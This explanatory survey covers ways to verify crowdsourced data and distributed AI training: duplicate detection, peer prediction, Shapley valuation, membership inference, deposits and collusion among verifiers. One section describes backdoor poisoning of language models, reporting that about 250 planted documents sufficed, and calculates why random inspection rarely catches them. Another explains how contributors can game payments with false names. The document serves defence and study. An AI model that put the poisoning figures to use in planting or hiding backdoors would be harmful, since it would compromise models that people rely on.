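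The right similarity threshold for catching altered copies depends on the data. Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested news articles and photos in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. A slightly altered article had a similarity of about 0.92 to its original, and 90% of honest pairs in the same category were below 0.26. For photos, the figures were 0.9998 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.95 would catch the altered photos but miss the altered articles. They simulated the alterations by adding random noise to the embeddings, so real paraphrases could be harder to catch.

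A threshold can also be too low. If record A resembles B, and B resembles C, the verifier may group all three even though A and C have little in common. In the news data, such chains merged too many honest contributors' records at thresholds below about 0.84, so the usable range was only 0.84 to 0.92.

Even a correct match doesn't show who copied whom. An earlier commitment is some evidence of originality, but the contributor who made it may have copied the record from elsewhere.

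### Items with known answers

When contributors label data, the verifier can mix in items whose answers it already knows. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the verifier hides 20 known items in the work and requires at least 16 correct answers. A careful labeller who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while someone who guesses every answer has a 0.6% chance. A labeller who takes care over half the items and guesses the rest is right 70% of the time and has a 24% chance of passing. With 100 known items and a pass mark of 80, that labeller's chance falls to about 2%, and careful labellers still almost always pass.

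The method fails if labellers can recognise the known items. For example, if everyone receives the same 20 known items but each ordinary item goes to only one person, two labellers can find the known items by comparing their lists. The verifier should therefore vary the known items and send some ordinary items to several people.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study a payment rule based on the same idea. A trusted evaluator labels a random share of the items. The verifier pays for those items according to whether the contributor's labels match, and pays for all the others unconditionally. If the evaluator checks 10% of the items and each is worth 10 cents, a careful labeller with 90% accuracy earns only 0.4 cents more per item than someone who guesses:

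$$0.1 \times (0.9-0.5) \times 10 = 0.4$$

If careful work takes more than 0.4 cents' worth of effort, guessing still pays better, so the verifier has to check more items or raise the reward for a match. Even so, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this simple rule gives stronger incentives than many rules based on agreement between contributors, and needs fewer trusted labels.

### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

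Some questions, such as whether a reply is polite, have no answer the verifier can look up. For such questions, *peer prediction* pays contributors according to how their answers relate to those of others. Payment can't depend on agreement alone, because everyone could then earn the maximum by always answering "polite".

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) introduced a rule that deducts the agreement expected without any effort. Suppose Ana and Ben both label reply 1, Ana also labels reply 2, and Ben also labels reply 3. They don't know which replies the rule will use for which purpose. If $a$ stands for Ana's answers and $b$ for Ben's, each of them scores

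$$\mathbf{1}[a_1=b_1]-\mathbf{1}[a_2=b_3]$$

where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. They gain a point for agreeing about the same reply and lose one for giving matching answers about different replies.

The following example uses probabilities from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). Two honest labellers both find a reply polite 40% of the time and both find it impolite 30% of the time, so they agree about the same reply 70% of the time. Each answers "polite" for 55% of replies, so their answers about different replies match with a probability of $0.55^2+0.45^2$, or 50.5%. Honest labellers therefore score $0.70-0.505$, or 0.195, on average. If both always answer "polite", they gain one point for matching on the same reply and lose one for matching on different replies, so they score zero. Random guessing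 also scores zero on average.

#### How labellers can collude

Ana and Ben can do better by agreeing to answer "polite" whenever a reply has an even number of letters. They will then always agree about the same reply but match on different replies only about half the time, so they score 0.5 on average without judging politeness at all. The rule rewards any shared signal, even one unrelated to the question, a weakness that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown pointed out and Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge.

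Labellers could produce the same effect without conspiring. If they all paste the replies into the same chatbot and it gives everyone the same answers, 55% of which are "polite", they also score about 0.5. Known-answer items can expose this, but only on questions the chatbot gets wrong.

#### Scales and richer impressions

The rule works less well with rating scales. Someone who gives an essay four stars may expect others to give it five, but the rule pays only for exact matches. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades from a large online course broke the condition that the rule needs. Their own version rewards every pair of answers $i$ and $j$ that occurs together more often than chance would predict:

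$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)>0$$

They prove that, if labellers have no other signal to coordinate on, no joint strategy pays more in equilibrium than honesty.

Even with only two labels, labellers have to reduce a detailed impression to one of them. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models this as a cut-off, such as how rude a reply must be before it counts as impolite. It shows that a given cut-off is stable only under certain conditions, so labellers who are honest about their impressions may still have a reason to use a different cut-off from the one the verifier intended.

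*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Some participants answer questions, and others, called experts, estimate how much one answer helps to predict another. The paper proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and many experts, so hardly anyone can gain by lying when the others are honest. The proof doesn't rule out gains for a group that lies together.

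Evidence on how real people respond to rewards for truthful answers is weak. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for giving such rewards and found few convincing tests of whether they make people more honest, partly because most of the rules are too complex to explain to participants. Experiments have also given conflicting results on how often people settle on useless answers. Shnayder and colleagues consider the experiment in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues) compelling evidence that this is a real problem, but they also cite a study in which it didn't seem to be.

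### Valuing data by its effect on the model

A verifier can measure how useful a contributor's data is by training models with and without it. Suppose contributors A and B supply the same articles, and C supplies different ones that cover some of the same topics. The verifier trains a model on each combination of their data and measures how many percentage points of accuracy it gains.

| Data used | Gain |
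|---|---|
| A, B, or both | 6 |
| C | 5 |
| C with A, B, or both | 8 |

*Leave-one-out* measures a contributor's value as the drop in gain when its data is removed. Removing C reduces the gain from 8 to 6, so C's value is 2. A and B contributed the same articles, so removing either one alone doesn't change the gain. Both therefore receive zero, although removing them together would reduce the gain by 3 points.

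The *Shapley value* spreads the credit more evenly. Each contributor's credit is the gain it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, where $U(S)$ is the gain from training on the data of group $S$, the value of contributor $i$ is

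$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 8, and contributors with the same effect receive the same amount. Leave-one-out guarantees only the second property. According to *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025), it pays less than the Shapley value when contributors have similar data and more when their data are complementary and necessary. If two datasets are worthless without each other, leave-one-out credits each contributor with the entire gain, so it pays out twice what the data are worth.

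#### What the estimates cost

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model for every combination of contributors, which is 7 models for three contributors and more than a million for twenty. Researchers usually sample random orders of contributors instead, but each order still requires training many models. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on small text datasets, which it says matches the largest scale reached in research on making the calculation more efficient.

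Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by estimating each record's contribution while the model trains. At each step, they compare the record's gradient with the gradient on a separate validation text. If both point in the same direction, training on the record should lower the loss on the validation text. For a record $z$ used at a step with parameters $\theta$ and step size $\eta$, the estimated reduction is

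$$\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z_{\text{val}})\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

Adding up a record's estimated effect on the loss at each step gives its value for that run. With enough memory, the fastest version of this method takes about as long as ordinary training. In tests on GPT-2, the estimate for a single step was usually within 10% of the true change in loss.

About 16% of the Pile, a carefully prepared collection of training text, received a negative value. When Wang and colleagues removed this text, training was faster and produced a better model. A negative value is a reason to inspect a record but not evidence of cheating. A record's value also depends on the validation text and on when the model saw the record, since general text helps most early in training and specialised text helps more later.

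#### Why the values are noisy

The same record can affect the model in one training run and make no difference in the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model twice, changing only the order of two images. One image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Averaging over many runs helps, but it can hide how consistent a record's effect is. Suppose removing one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. Both have the same average effect, but a verifier who retrains once will probably see an improvement only from removing the first.

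The validation data and the choice of method add more uncertainty. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) found that noise in the validation data can greatly reduce the number of records with positive values, even when the records are unchanged. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found low agreement between different kinds of method on the scores for a complete training set. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts to their source, and found that none was best at all three.

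These values can help a verifier decide what to inspect or which large datasets to buy. They are a poor basis for paying thousands of people small amounts for individual records, because many of the differences in pay would be due to chance.

#### Earning more by copying or splitting

Suppose B in the example is really A, contributing a copy of its own data under a second name. If A had taken part only once, its Shapley value would have been 4.5. With two names it earns 2.5 twice, or 5, and C's value falls from 3.5 to 3, even though the copy doesn't improve the model.

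A contributor can also gain by splitting its data among several names, without copying any of it. Burnat and Davidson consider two contributors whose data are useful only in combination, so each receives half the value. If one divides its dataset between two names and all three datasets are necessary, each name receives a third and that contributor gets two thirds. With ten names, it would get ten elevenths. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every submitted name exactly its Shapley value and also prevent contributors from gaining by using false names.

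In simulations with eight contributors, splitting a dataset between three names increased a contributor's pay 1.60-fold, and adding copies increased it 1.74-fold. Grouping near-duplicates and valuing each group once eliminated the gain from copying, leaving the contributor with 0.96 times its honest pay. The gain from splitting remained, because the parts contained no similar records to link them. Grouping records too loosely raised that gain to 1.84-fold. To detect splitting, a verifier needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity checks or shared payment details.

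*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) removes the gain from splitting by valuing every record separately and paying each contributor the sum for its records. Dividing the same records between more names then doesn't change the total payment. But adding copies changes the set of records, so the verifier still has to find duplicates. Valuing records separately also requires many more evaluations, each of which normally means training a model. Even with the paper's faster method, the number of evaluations grows slightly faster than the number of records.

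### Looking for planted documents

Data valuation is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a poisoned document may have no effect on the validation text. Random inspection may miss a backdoor because an attacker may need very few documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number of documents needed stayed about the same, although the larger models trained on much more text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

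Earlier work assumed that attackers would need to control a certain percentage of the data, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. If attackers need only a fixed number of documents, the number of documents that must be randomly checked grows in proportion to the dataset. Anthropic cautions that the fixed-number result may not hold for larger models or more harmful backdoors.

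Suppose a verifier inspects 10,000 documents chosen at random from 100 million, of which 250 are poisoned. The probability of finding at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^{250}\approx 2.5\%$$

The verifier would have to inspect about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. At one minute each, this would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The 95% figure assumes that an inspector would recognise a poisoned document on sight.

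#### Checks that do better

A program can scan every document and select unusual ones for people to read. Suppose it scans 100 million documents and flags 0.1% of the clean ones and 80% of the poisoned ones, or about 100,000 clean documents and 200 poisoned ones. If inspectors read a random 10,000 of the flagged documents, which is the same amount of work as before, they can expect to find about 20 poisoned ones and are almost certain to find at least one.

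This works only if the program flags the poisoned documents as unusual. If an attacker knows how it works and gets all but five of the 250 documents past it, the chance of finding one falls to 41%. Other searches can look for patterns across documents, such as an odd phrase that recurs in otherwise unrelated texts. Documents that plant the same backdoor need something in common for the model to learn, though an attacker may be able to disguise it.

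Knowing where the documents came from helps only if it gives the verifier a reason to suspect someone. Suppose 1,000 contributors each supplied 100,000 documents, and one of them supplied all 250 poisoned documents. If the verifier reads ten documents from each contributor, it has only a 2.5% chance of finding a poisoned one. If it instead reads 10,000 documents from the guilty contributor, it will almost certainly find some.

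If someone notices strange behaviour in the finished model, the verifier can try to trace it back to the training data. Panda and colleagues did this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned on instructions that included poisoned examples meant to change its opinions. Their method measures how easily one could tell, from a training batch's effect on the behaviour, whether the batch included the suspected records. They report that it reliably identified the poisoned examples. A verifier can't use this approach on a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

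Tracing also becomes harder when the training data contain several copies of the same information or misleading passages on the same subject. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows this by fine-tuning models on invented facts whose correct sources are known. The relevant evidence is usually in a few tokens, so averaging over a whole document obscures it. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens increased the share of correct sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This suggests that a verifier looking for a short planted passage should score small parts of each document.

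Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because attackers must choose their documents before the defenders inspect the data and the model. To benefit from this, a verifier has to keep the original data and search it again when better methods appear.

### Testing what a finished model was trained on

Sometimes the verifier has only the finished model. A publisher may want to know whether a company trained on its articles without permission, or a client may want to confirm that a provider used the data it was given. *Membership inference* estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, since models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text.

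Membership inference tests usually give weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular record. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which the usual methods did barely better than chance. Large models are typically trained on most documents only about once, so each document leaves little trace. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the trace gets weaker as models and datasets grow and the number of passes through the data falls. A record may also have a low loss because it is easy to predict or because the model was trained on a similar one.

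#### Pooling many records

Weak evidence from many records can add up. Suppose a test score is higher for training records by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. Using it to classify single records would be right only about 52% of the time. If the verifier compares $n$ suspected records with $n$ records that the model has never seen, the expected difference in standard errors is

$$z=0.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

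With 1,000 records on each side, $z$ is about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high only about 1% of the time. With 4,000 on each side, $z$ is 4.5, which is too high to plausibly be chance.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) uses this approach. It calculates many membership scores for each record, uses some of the records to learn how to weight the scores, and tests whether the combined scores are higher for the suspected data. With 1,000 records, it correctly distinguished training text from unused text for Pythia-12b, a model with public training data. The p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, were always below 0.1. That threshold is too lenient for an accusation, because a publisher using it to test models from 20 innocent companies would expect to make two false accusations.

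*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the method to single documents by combining evidence from their paragraphs. To learn how to weight this evidence, it uses 1,000 records known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be. An outsider testing a commercial model will rarely have records labeled this way.

#### False positives

Pooling works only if the sole difference between the two sets of records is whether the model trained on them. If the suspected articles are from 2023 and the comparison articles are from 2026, the newer articles will have a higher loss even if the model trained on neither set, because they mention events the model has never encountered. *Excess Separability* concludes that such differences explain much of the success earlier studies reported for single records.

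Adding more records doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. A style difference that shifts the scores by only 0.05 standard deviations produces a $z$ of 1.1 with 1,000 records on each side, but 3.5 with 10,000. The test would then appear to give strong evidence of training that never happened.

Data owners can prevent this by setting aside a random part of a dataset before release, keeping it secret and publishing a commitment to both parts. The two parts will then differ only by chance, and the commitment shows that the owner didn't choose the comparison records afterwards. If the released part later scores much higher than the secret part, the model probably trained on it. The result doesn't establish where the developer got the data, which may have come from someone else's copy.

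A test that finds no difference is much weaker evidence, because a model can train on a dataset once and retain too little trace of it to detect. A client that needs to know whether particular text was included or left out should therefore have records made during training, such as the searchable certificates that Liu and Sharma's attestation program produces.

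## Deposits, penalties and collusion

A verifier that examines only a small share of the work will miss most isolated cheating, but it can still deter cheats if the penalty for failing an audit is large enough. Hyperbolic, the company behind one of the schemes below, gives the example of a $10 train ticket and a $100 fine for travelling without one. If inspectors check more than one passenger in ten, buying a ticket is cheaper on average than risking the fine.

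An anonymous contributor could refuse to pay a fine, so most schemes collect a *deposit* in advance. The contributor gets it back after passing an audit and loses some or all of it after failing one.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a client pays a provider a reward $R$ for a training run that costs $C$ to do honestly. The audit wrongly fails honest work with probability $\eta$, and a provider that fails loses the reward and a penalty $L$ from its deposit. An honest provider earns on average

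$$(1-\eta)R-\eta L-C$$

A cheating provider spends only $C'$, and the audit detects it with probability $p$. If it escapes, it may also gain a private benefit $V$, such as a payment from someone who wants a backdoor in the model. It earns on average

$$(1-p)(R+V)-pL-C'$$

Su and colleagues require honest work to pay more than cheating, which gives the condition

$$(p-\eta)(R+L)>(C-C')+(1-p)V$$

If the reward is 1,000, cheating saves 500, the detection probability is 5% and the false rejection rate is 0.5%, then without a private benefit $0.045 \times (1{,}000+L)$ must exceed 500, so the penalty $L$ must exceed about 10,100. If undetected cheating is also worth 100,000 to the provider, the same expression must exceed 95,500, so the penalty must exceed about 2.1 million.

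A penalty that large would also drive away honest providers. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, they would lose about 10,600 per job on average, more than ten times the reward. Even with a tenth as many false rejections, they would lose about 960. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that enforcement is hardest to design for networks that audit computing by sampling outputs, and advises them to work on reliable checks first.

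Deposits work much better against providers that only want to save money. The example makes deposits look less effective because it combines a large saving with a small chance of detection. An audit of 25 out of 500 intervals has a 5% chance of catching a provider that falsifies a single interval, but if the whole run costs 500, skipping one interval saves only 1. Skipping a tenth of the run saves 50, but the audit detects the cheating 93% of the time. In both cases, the risk of losing the reward is enough to deter the provider without any deposit. A saboteur, however, might gain the full 100,000 from a single interval.

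#### OVIG's deposits

Su and colleagues calculated the deposits for their million-step fine-tuning run. With 2,000-step intervals, the amounts are as follows.

| Audit fraction | Committee's cost | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,435.68 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493.09 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $255.84 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $180.90 |

Each deposit is almost exactly $24.34 divided by the audit fraction, plus the committee's cost. The deposits therefore appear to leave out false rejections and any private benefit from cheating. Allowing for a 0.5% false rejection rate would roughly double the deposit at a 1% audit fraction, before subtracting the reward. A private benefit of $10,000 would raise the deposit at a 5% audit fraction to more than $190,000.

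More auditing doesn't always reduce the deposit, because the penalty must also cover the committee's fee. With one-step intervals, which take much longer to audit, the required deposit rises from $714 at an audit fraction of 10% to $868 at 15%.

The deposit needed also depends on how often the contributor cheats. *OPFL* (2026), which applies deposits to federated learning, bases the deposit on the probability of catching a contributor that skips its work in all of 100 rounds. Auditing each round with a probability of 10% catches such a contributor almost every time, and a probability of 1% is enough to catch it 63% of the time. Cutting the audit probability from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the deposit by only 1.59, compared with 9.5 in OVIG. But OPFL's smaller deposit would do little to deter someone who can gain a lot by cheating in one round.

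### Why verifiers stop checking

A deposit deters cheating only if verifiers check the work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, describe the *verifier's dilemma*. If penalties stop contributors from cheating, every check passes, so a verifier can save effort by reporting a pass without checking, and cheating becomes profitable again once verifiers do this.

*opML* (2024), a system for running AI models on a blockchain, gives the break-even point. If a check costs the verifier $c$, catching a cheat earns it $B$ and missing one costs it $M$, checking pays only when the probability of cheating is at least

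$$\frac{c}{B+M}$$

With a cost of 10, a reward of 900 and a loss of 100, a rational verifier stops checking once fewer than 1% of results are false. Contributors can then cheat at just under that rate without risk.

Raising the contributor's deposit reduces how often the verifier needs to check. It doesn't lower the break-even rate of cheating unless some of the money goes to the verifier, because that rate depends on the verifier's own costs and rewards. Raising the verifier's reward from 900 to 9,000 lowers the rate to about 0.1%, but no finite reward lowers it to zero.

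Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that verifiers can report only a pass or a fail, that honest work always passes, and that checking costs something. Under these conditions, no payment rule can make it stable for both sides to always be honest. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that the problem also affects audits of training. OVIG avoids it by assuming that most committee members are honest.

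*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes rewarding verifiers for finding errors and penalizing them for false alarms, but verifiers can earn these rewards only if there are errors to find. *TAO* therefore adds compulsory random audits to voluntary challenges. If volunteers challenge 3% of claims and the system audits another 2%, the total falls from 5% to 2% when the volunteers stop checking. Deposits would then have to be about 2.5 times as large to deter cheating.

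#### Planted errors

A system can plant deliberate errors, often called flags, and reward verifiers for finding them. If 5% of items contain a flag and each check costs 10, a reward of more than 200 per flag makes checking profitable even when nobody cheats.

In *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design in which participants train models, a dishonest contributor can also try to pass off false work as a flag. A check on a false stage of training then has a 50% chance of exposing it, instead of 100%, so the verifier has to check about twice as many stages.

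Flags expose lazy verifiers, but someone still has to decide whether a verifier is lying. Zhao and colleagues combine flags with peer prediction, the approach described earlier for paying labellers. At least two verifiers check each item, which adds at least one duplicate check per item to the overhead of the flags. The payments cover the cost of honest checking and give a verifier that skips the check no expected profit. The basic guarantee assumes that the other verifiers are honest, although Zhao and colleagues also design the payments to withstand some collusion.

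### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, ask verifiers for the result itself instead of a verdict. Zhao and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only reports of pass or fail. The protocol, which Zhang and Wang developed at Hyperbolic, works as follows:

1. The network chooses a contributor at random to do a calculation that everyone else could repeat.
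2. With probability $p$, the network also chooses one or more verifiers at random. They repeat the calculation without seeing the contributor's result. If there is no check, the contributor receives its reward.
3. If all the results match, everyone receives a reward. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was honest. Honest participants receive their rewards and the others lose a penalty $S$.

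In the version for AI models, the user compares fingerprints of the two answers. If the fingerprints differ, the network's members vote on who is at fault, and a decision requires a two-thirds majority.

With one verifier per check, Zhang and Wang conclude that cheating doesn't pay if

$$p>\frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the calculation, $R$ is the reward and $r$ is the share of the network that the cheat controls. If the cost is 1, the reward 2, the penalty 98 and the share 20%, the network has to check only slightly more than 1.25% of results. Zhang and Wang claim that universal honesty is then the only *Nash equilibrium* in pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

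#### What the claim assumes

Zhang and Wang assume that two participants who aren't colluding never return the same result unless both did the work honestly. This could fail in their own example of cheating, in which a server that should run the language model Llama-2-70B secretly runs the smaller 13-billion-parameter version. The protocol gives both servers the same random seed and makes their machines calculate identically, so two servers that independently use the smaller model would return the same answer. If nearly every server did this, an honest one would disagree with the others and might lose the vote, so universal cheating could be stable too.

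The condition also leaves out any private benefit from cheating. Adding a benefit $V$ to the cheat's gains in Zhang and Wang's model gives

$$p>\frac{C+V}{(1-r)(R+S+V)}$$

With $V=50$ in the example, the network has to check 42.5% of results instead of 1.25%, so here too, rare checks deter cost-cutters much better than saboteurs.

### Making verifiers show their work

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also requires evidence that verifiers did the calculation, but it allows for small rounding differences. It checks text that a language model has generated, not training. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and commits to its own internal results before it receives those of the worker that wrote the text. It then compares the two sets and commits to a vote. Finally, it must reveal a randomly selected portion of its results. A verifier that skipped the calculation can't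 produce numbers close enough to the worker's, so it loses its deposit.

The system also uses the same format for ordinary jobs and checks. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents participants from working carefully on the checks and guessing on the ordinary jobs.

Checking takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate the text. In tests on ten machines, VeriLLM caught lazy verifiers more than 99.9% of the time, on average within three seconds, but the chosen limits also rejected 1.9% of honest results. If workers lost a deposit after every rejection and cheats had less than a 1.9% chance of being caught, no penalty could make honesty pay better, because $p-\eta$ would be negative. Su and colleagues' condition therefore sets a minimum audit rate as well as a minimum deposit.

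VeriLLM's low cost wouldn't carry over to training, because replaying an interval takes about as much computation as the original work.

### Collusion between contributors and verifiers

A contributor can defeat VeriLLM's evidence requirement by sending its internal results to a colluding verifier, which can then commit to them as its own. The usual defence is to choose verifiers at random after the contributor has committed to its results, so it can't know in advance whom to approach. This doesn't help if the contributor already controls many of the verifiers.

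Suppose 30 of 100 potential verifiers are dishonest and work together. A random committee of five has a dishonest majority 16% of the time. Expanding the committee to 21 reduces this to 1.4%, but checking then takes more than four times as much computation. In OVIG, with 5% of intervals replayed, the extra computation would rise from about 14% of that used for training to about 60%.

If a contributor loses its deposit when even one independent verifier disagrees, checking more results can take less computation than adding verifiers to each check. In the Proof of Sampling example, using two verifiers per check instead of one lowers the required audit rate only from 1.25% to 1.04% but doubles the computation per check. This depends on honest arbitration.

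#### Appeals

VeriLLM lets a rejected worker appeal to a second, usually larger committee. In Wang and colleagues' example, an accepted worker earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. A worker that appeals earns the full 6 if it wins, but its total loss rises to 10 if it loses. Appealing is therefore better on average than accepting the rejection only if the worker has more than a 50% chance of winning. Only honest workers have such a chance, as long as enough of all potential verifiers are honest.

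The appeal requires a second round of checks and delays the result. It protects honest workers better than it protects clients, because a dishonest worker won't appeal when a committee colluding with it accepts its false result. Wang and colleagues let a dissenting verifier request another round, but their example payments don't include a reward for doing so.

*EigenAI* (2026) adds light random audits, in which a few other participants repeat a calculation but can't impose a penalty. These audits, which usage fees could fund, are meant to make collusion risky even when nobody has filed a complaint. Confiscating a deposit requires a formal challenge and, for example, a two-thirds majority on a new committee. A high threshold protects honest contributors from a corrupt committee, but it also lets slightly more than a third of the members block a justified penalty.

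Bribes are harder to prevent when the private benefit is large. A saboteur who would gain 100,000 could offer three members of a five-member committee 30,000 each. Deposits below 30,000 wouldn't deter those members from accepting, even if a later audit were certain to expose them. Larger deposits would help, but fewer people could afford to serve as verifiers.

### One party under many names

Choosing participants at random offers little protection if one person can register hundreds of names. In the Proof of Sampling example, if the cheat controls 20 of 100 nodes and registers another 700 under new names, its share of the network rises to 90% and the required audit rate rises from 1.25% to 10%.

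Requiring a deposit for every name makes extra names expensive. At 98 per name, the 700 extra names would tie up 68,600. A network can also choose verifiers in proportion to their deposits, as EigenAI does for its committees, so that splitting a deposit among several names gains nothing. But this gives more power to the wealthy, and Bittensor's stake was already highly concentrated. Payment rules can also discourage splitting, although Gauntlet's squared payments don't always do so. Identity checks are more direct, but they sacrifice anonymity and open entry.

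If anyone can challenge a result, an attacker could flood the system with false challenges. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* sets out two requirements for blockchain dispute systems: they should let anyone take part, and they should resist attackers with many identities. TAO requires both challengers and contributors to put up a deposit. This makes false challenges expensive, but it may also stop an honest outsider who can't afford the deposit from reporting a real error.

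### Behaving well until trusted

A good record can make cheating cheaper if the system relaxes its penalties for trusted participants. *TRUST* (2025), a framework in which people and programs vote on the quality of an AI system's reasoning, gives each human voter a reputation $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If a vote is wrong, the voter loses money with probability

$$p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})(1-\rho)$$

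This spares reliable voters some penalties for honest mistakes. Suppose the chance of a penalty after a wrong vote ranges from 10% to 50%, depending on reputation. A newcomer with a reputation of zero faces a 50% chance, but a voter with a reputation of 0.9 faces only 14%. If each new vote counts for a tenth of the reputation, 22 correct votes raise a newcomer's reputation to 0.9, and one wrong vote then reduces it only to about 0.81. Someone could therefore vote honestly on 22 minor questions to lower the risk of a penalty for cheating on an important one.

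The remedy is to audit every contributor at some minimum rate and to base the penalty on what a contributor could gain from the current job, regardless of its record. The verifier then gives up most of what it could save by auditing trusted contributors less often.

A contributor could also cheat and withdraw its deposit before anyone notices. VeriLLM holds deposits for a fixed period after a participant leaves, so that open disputes can still lead to a penalty. A backdoor might go unnoticed for a year, and the holding period would have to be at least that long to cover it. If borrowing costs 10% a year, a deposit of 10,100 costs the contributor about 84 when held for a month and 1,010 when held for a year, which is more than the whole reward in the earlier example.

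### Honest contributors who can't afford a deposit

A hobbyist with one graphics card might do honest work but be unable to afford a $2,400 deposit. In OVIG, raising the audit fraction from 1% to 10% lowers the deposit by about $2,180 and adds about $11 to the committee's cost. This is worthwhile for a contributor without savings, although the extra checking costs about a quarter as much as the training itself.

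Newcomers can also start without a deposit and build one up from withheld pay. Until they have built one, the verifier has little to take from them, so it should give them only small jobs or keep their work out of the model, as BTARD does with newcomers' gradients. The drawback is that honest newcomers work for little or no immediate reward, and the project can't use all their work.

Letting contributors use one deposit for several jobs at once saves them money but can make cheating profitable. Suppose ten jobs like the one in the first example share a deposit of 10,111, which is just enough for one job, and the contributor can lose it only once. Cheating on all ten saves 5,000, while the expected loss of rewards and deposit rises by only about 4,000. To keep the same deterrent, the verifier has to reserve a separate deposit for each job, which again favours contributors with more money.

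## Many separate runs under one regulator

When a company trains a model on its own machines, a regulator can't refuse an update as a coordinator could, or withhold payment as a client could. It may not know that the run exists. The runs it does know about have different owners, models, data and software, so it can't find a bad run by comparing it with the others, the way a coordinator can find a bad update.

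Nor can the regulator sample a run that is missing from its list. Suppose ten of the 1,000 training runs in a country break the rules, and the owners of only two of those ten have registered them. Even a perfect audit of every registered run would find two violations and miss eight. For a single violating run, the detection probability is

$$P = c \cdot a$$

where $c$ is the probability that the run is on the list and $a$ is the audit fraction. If $c$ is 20% and the regulator audits 10% of the list, it has a 2% chance of finding the run. Auditing the whole list would raise this only to 20%. People who plan to break a rule have the most reason not to register, so $c$ is probably lower for violators than for everyone else.

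### Adding small runs together

Laws on large training runs usually apply above a threshold of computation. A developer could stay below it by dividing the training into smaller runs, unless the threshold applies to their combined computation. For a regulator, aggregation is therefore a rule for deciding which runs count toward the same model and who is responsible for the total.

#### The European Union's one-third test

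Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be among the most capable. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. The provider must estimate the total computation before that run starts and track it afterwards. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

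A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of a fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for an original model in the high-risk class and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

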